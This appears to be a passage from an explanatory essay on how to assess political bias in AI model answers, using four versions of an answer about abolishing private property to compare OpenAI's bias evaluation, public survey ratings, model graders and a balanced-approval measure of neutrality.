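By this test, the claim that ownership encourages people to invest is factual. The economists Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky found good evidence for it in *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010). In 1981, squatters occupied land on the outskirts of Buenos Aires, and the government later expropriated it to give to them. Some of the former owners accepted compensation and others went to court, so some families received legal titles while their neighbours had to wait. The families with titles invested more in their houses. Who got a title depended on the former owners' decisions, so differences between the families probably don't explain the extra investment.

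This supports what versions C and D claim about investment, but it is a poor argument against ever taking private property, because the government had to take the land from someone else to give out these titles. It also concerns family homes, so it is weak evidence about whether private companies invest more than public ones.

The claim about work is factual too, but the evidence is more mixed. The prospect of owning something may well make people work harder, but studies have found that lottery winners tend to work a little less after they win.

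The hardest factual claim to establish is that private property explains why some societies are more prosperous. Countries that protect property often also have honest courts and good schools, and a rich country can more easily pay for all of these. China's economy grew very fast from the 1980s, although the country did not describe private property as inviolable in its constitution until 2004.

Whether private property makes a society freer is mainly a question of values. Two people could agree that the police will remove Jennifer's employees from the steel factory and still disagree about whether this makes the employees less free or only stops them from taking what isn't theirs. Version C puts "freer" next to "more prosperous", so a reader could easily take both for research findings.

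Whether owners deserve their property is also a question of values. Version D's point about inheritance is a strong objection to defending private property on the grounds that owners have earned it. It is much weaker against Nozick, who thought people can be entitled to things they did nothing to deserve, such as gifts.

The assessor should check the factual claims against research and shouldn't count one as biased just because the right likes it. Research can't settle the value claims, but the assessor can check whether the model attributes them to someone or mentions a rival view. Version C does neither for its claim about freedom.

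### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades differences of this kind. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics taken from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has a neutral prompt, plus a mildly slanted prompt and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded".

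OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model then graded each answer for five kinds of bias. The table applies them to the four versions.

| Kind of bias | What counts | The four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal political expression | The model presents a political opinion as its own | Clearest in C; partly in D; only the verdict in A and B |
| Asymmetric coverage | The model emphasises one side where several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one side | C and B; hardly D; A covers neither side |
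| User invalidation | The model dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance with scare quotes | None, unless the user had argued for a ban |
| User escalation | The model repeats and amplifies the user's political stance | C, if the user was already hostile to socialism |
| Political refusal | The model declines to answer without a valid reason under OpenAI's Model Spec | None |

Two of these problems depend on what the user wrote. Suppose a tenant asks, "My landlord lives off my wages, so why isn't private property illegal?" Version C would dismiss the complaint, while version D would at least address it. If the user instead asked why communists want to steal what hard-working people have built, version C would encourage the user's anger. An assessor who asks the property question only in neutral terms will miss both problems.

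The other difficulty is the word "legitimate". If abolishing private property isn't a legitimate view, version C leaves out no legitimate side, so its coverage can't be asymmetric. If it is, even version B is biased. OpenAI's definition of personal expression also has no exception for opinions that nearly everyone shares, so a strict grader could mark down the bare "no" in version A, even though the user asked for a verdict.

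OpenAI scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard didn't score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. When an answer was biased, the model had usually stated an opinion as its own, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's language. The models rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

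OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that the public probably perceives more bias.

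A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still refers to this evaluation and gives no scores for newer models. Others have tested those models with different methods. GPT-5.5 did well on Anthropic's test, which Phan and colleagues ran, but badly on the Washington Post's.

### How Americans rated answers from 24 models

OpenAI measured answers against its own written standard, while Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked the public. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected 180,126 judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. The Post later reused the questions.

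The respondents compared answers in pairs. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the researchers asked them which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then asked the direction of the bias.

Harrison reports that respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in all eight companies' models, while Democrats saw a weaker one, in seven companies' models. Respondents saw the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, about four times that in Google's, which had the weakest. Fox Business gives scores for two models, where a negative number means a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents saw it as favouring the Democrats on 27 topics and neither party on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw it as favouring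 the Democrats on six topics, the Republicans on three and neither on 21.

The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence. People with strong views tend to think even-handed coverage is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If the models had been neutral and this effect explained the ratings, Democrats should have seen a right lean. When the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025, Democrats still saw a left lean in three of the five major models whose ratings Free Systems breaks down by party.

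Some of the perceived lean came from omissions. When asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolishing it because an execution leaves no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. Version C has the same fault in the other direction by leaving out tenants, employees and inheritance.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed models to be neutral. Respondents found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". A Google model's answer on the death penalty also gave strong arguments from both sides, so the improvement wasn't only a matter of tone. But tone may have contributed, and an assessor should be wary of it, because a model could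 add "this is a complex issue" to version C without giving the user any objection to private property.

Republicans rated Republican-leaning answers higher than other respondents did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-leaning ones. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a perceived lean.

On the property question, this method would work well for detecting a partisan lean but poorly for detecting a broader ideological commitment. Hardly any American would think version A favours a party, though some Democrats might find version C a little Republican. But respondents can only report a lean they notice, and someone who has always assumed that owning things makes people free will read version C as a plain statement of fact.

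Perceptions can also be wrong about facts, as Hall told Harrison. A true claim may seem biased to people who dislike it. The study mostly avoids this problem because its topics depend on values, but the claim about property and investment is factual.

### Whether models can grade one another

Surveys on this scale are too expensive to run for every new model, so companies use models as graders. Hall objects to this in Free Systems, particularly when a company's own model does the grading. If training has given a model a political lean, the model may not recognise that lean in its answers, much as partisan people rarely consider themselves biased. Hall also argues that models' grades often differ from how Americans see the same answers, and that the public won't trust a company that marks its own work. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which develops the Llama models, on matters unrelated to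 this research.)

Part of the evidence for the second objection comes from the same study, in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutral answers when instructed to, but couldn't assess bias as the respondents did. The researchers tested models from early 2025, and later ones may be better.

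More recent evidence is mixed. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had three people rate 100 answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right) and compared their average with that of three model judges. The correlation was 0.626, so the models' ratings accounted for about 39% (0.626²) of the variation in the human ones. That is enough to detect a general tendency across many answers, but not to trust a model's grade for any single one.

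This figure probably understates how well the models judged the answers, because the researchers took all 100 answers from the condition in which the model judges agreed least. An average of three people's ratings is also noisy. If the average ratings of another three people correlated with these at 0.7, even a judge that knew the true average opinion would reach a correlation of only about √0.7, or 0.84. However, all three raters came from the researchers' own laboratory, so their opinions may not resemble the public's.

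*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), which looks at bias more broadly, is more favourable to model graders. Its model judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, and people generally gave higher bias ratings to the answers it rated as more biased. But people used less of the scale, rating answers the judge considered fair as more biased than it did, and those it considered very biased as slightly less so. If the same is true of political answers, a company that reports near-zero bias from a model grader should expect users to see more.

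Anthropic's checks are the best evidence that the choice of grader doesn't matter much, since Claude and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness more often than human graders did in a similar exercise. But two graders can agree because they miss the same things. When Anthropic compared the overall scores that different graders gave each model, the scores from two Claude graders correlated at more than 0.99, while those from a Claude grader and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86. So graders from the same company seem to share some judgments that other graders don't.

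Researchers have found partial remedies for bias in the judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude as the main judge and tested no Anthropic models, so the judge never graded its own family. The researchers also hid the countries' names in some answers to check whether the judge favoured particular countries, and the scores changed only slightly. Two people who rated 50 pairs without seeing the judge's scores agreed with it reasonably well.

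Hiding names wouldn't work for the property question, because a judge can't assess praise without knowing what the model is praising. But the assessor could swap the subject. The judge would grade version C and then a matching answer about public ownership:

> No, public ownership should not be illegal. Owning things together gives people some independence from landlords and employers, and it encourages them to look after one another, which is why societies with strong public services tend to be freer and more equal.

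A judge that finds this answer one-sided but passes version C has its own lean, at least if the factual claims in the two answers are about equally well supported.

The grade may also depend on who asked the question. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Judges from Anthropic and OpenAI rated every answer from −3 to +3. An assessor could use the same design for the property question, because with memory on, a model might give version C to a landlord and version D to a tenant, and a test from a new account would show neither.

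### Approval from both sides

Even a perfect grader needs a standard for the ideal answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is neutral when people on opposing sides of an issue approve of it as much as possible and about equally. They reason that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, as a mediator must.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, each from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Among the answers on the frontier, the neutral one has the smallest difference

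|s₁ − s₂|.

Stray and colleagues call this *maximum equal approval*. The frontier matters because a useless answer that both sides disliked equally would also get equal approval.

They tested the idea on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the normal answers of five different models. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues, read one answer on each and rated it on seven statements such as "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The participants didn't know which model had written each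 answer.

The table shows average approval from each side and how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT 5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
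| Llama Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The two sides approved of Grok's normal answers almost as evenly as they did the balanced ones, but Grok's were on the frontier for only 5% of issues because another answer usually got more approval from both sides. The other four models' normal answers got more approval from liberals. When people read a balanced answer instead of one from their own side, average approval fell by less than 10% on each side.

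The loss was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, and one wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Many people would probably react the same way to a balanced answer about abolishing private property.

Grouping people by their position on each issue is better than asking whether an answer favours Democrats or Republicans. Participants' opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, for instance, had little to do with the general liberal-conservative divide. But people can approve of an answer that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues expect misleading arguments to lose approval from the side they work against, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research.

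### Applying equal approval to the four versions

None of the 20 issues was about private property, so the approval scores below are invented. The first group wants most businesses to stay privately owned, and the second wants most of them to be publicly owned. The last row is a refusal to answer.

| Answer | Market supporters | Socialists | Difference | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bare "no" | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | No, B and D do better with both |
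| B: attributed reasons | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 | Yes |
| C: unqualified praise | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Yes |
| D: praise and objections | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No, B and D do better with both |

Version D is the most neutral answer. The two groups differ less on the refusal, but both prefer version B or D to it. Version A fails for the same reason, which is a little surprising because it adds the least to the verdict. On these figures, both groups prefer an answer that gives some reasons.

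The result depends on how much market supporters mind the objections. If they gave version D only 0.45, its difference would be 0.13 and it would still beat version B. But Stray and colleagues also consider a rule that picks the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. That rule would then choose version B over version D, because B's lower score is 0.50 and D's is 0.45. The rules gave similar results in the actual study, largely because the balanced answers got nearly equal approval from both sides.

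The result is even more sensitive to the choice of groups. Suppose the assessor divides people by party, and Republicans and Democrats give these scores:

| Version | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Version C now gets the most approval from both groups, so it is the only version on the frontier and counts as the most neutral. When the groups were market supporters and socialists, it was the least balanced of the four. A test of equal approval therefore detects an ideological commitment only if the assessor puts the people who reject that commitment in a separate group.

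### When one side is tiny

In the 2020 YouGov poll, 7% of Americans favoured abolishing private property. If they and the remaining 93% are treated as two sides with equal weight, each abolitionist's approval counts about 13 times as much as anyone else's (93 / 7 ≈ 13).

This can produce strange results. Suppose the large group gives version D 0.66 and the abolitionists give it 0.40. A fifth answer sets out the case for and against abolition without a verdict, and both groups give it 0.45. If those are the only two answers, both are on the frontier and the fifth is the neutral one. Choosing it over version D raises the abolitionists' approval by 0.05 but lowers the large group's by 0.21, and average approval across the whole population drops from 0.64 to 0.45.

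Stray and colleagues defend the extra weight for small groups by arguing that minorities often have less power. They also allow other rules, such as making approval proportional to each side's size. But with groups of 93% and 7%, strict proportionality would mean looking for an answer that the majority approves of 13 times as much as the minority does. This would favour version C, or something harsher, precisely because abolitionists hated it.

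It may be better to ask first whether abolitionists should count as a side. Stray and colleagues compare this to the problem that Wikipedia's editors face when they decide which views are too fringe for an article. They suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* people, any group of at least

*n* / *k*

people with similar views is guaranteed representation. With two positions, a group needs half the population to be sure of a place. Abolitionists, with 7%, would need an answer that covered 15 positions, and nobody wants to read that. In Russia, where 15% of respondents in the World Values Survey gave the answer most favourable to government ownership, seven positions would be enough.

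The representation rule decides whether to include a view by how many people hold it. Hand's test for teachers depends on the quality of the arguments instead, so it would include Cohen's argument about freedom even in a country with no socialists. The representation rule would leave that argument out until enough people believed it. Stray and colleagues accept this consequence, and they have a point that someone would otherwise have to judge which arguments are good enough. But under their rule a model may leave out an objection because it is unpopular, which is a poor reason if the objection is sound.

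Someone also has to choose the question that divides people into sides. For gun control, Stray and colleagues found three common poll questions and chose one about whether it is more important to protect gun ownership or control it, partly because pollsters had asked it in 39 surveys. Pollsters rarely ask about abolishing private property, so this method would probably pick a milder question, such as whether the government should own the largest corporations. That question would divide people into two large sides, avoiding the problem of the tiny one. Version D would then have to satisfy people who want publicly owned railways or oil companies, and its objections might change.

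The argument that small groups are usually weak also fails for some divisions over property. Landlords are far fewer than tenants, so if these were the two sides, equal approval would give each landlord more weight than each tenant. Stray and colleagues reply to worries about power that people often dispute which side has more of it, so they start by treating the sides equally. That is reasonable for abortion but harder to defend when the question is whether some people should own the homes that others live in, because the law already gives landlords the power to evict.
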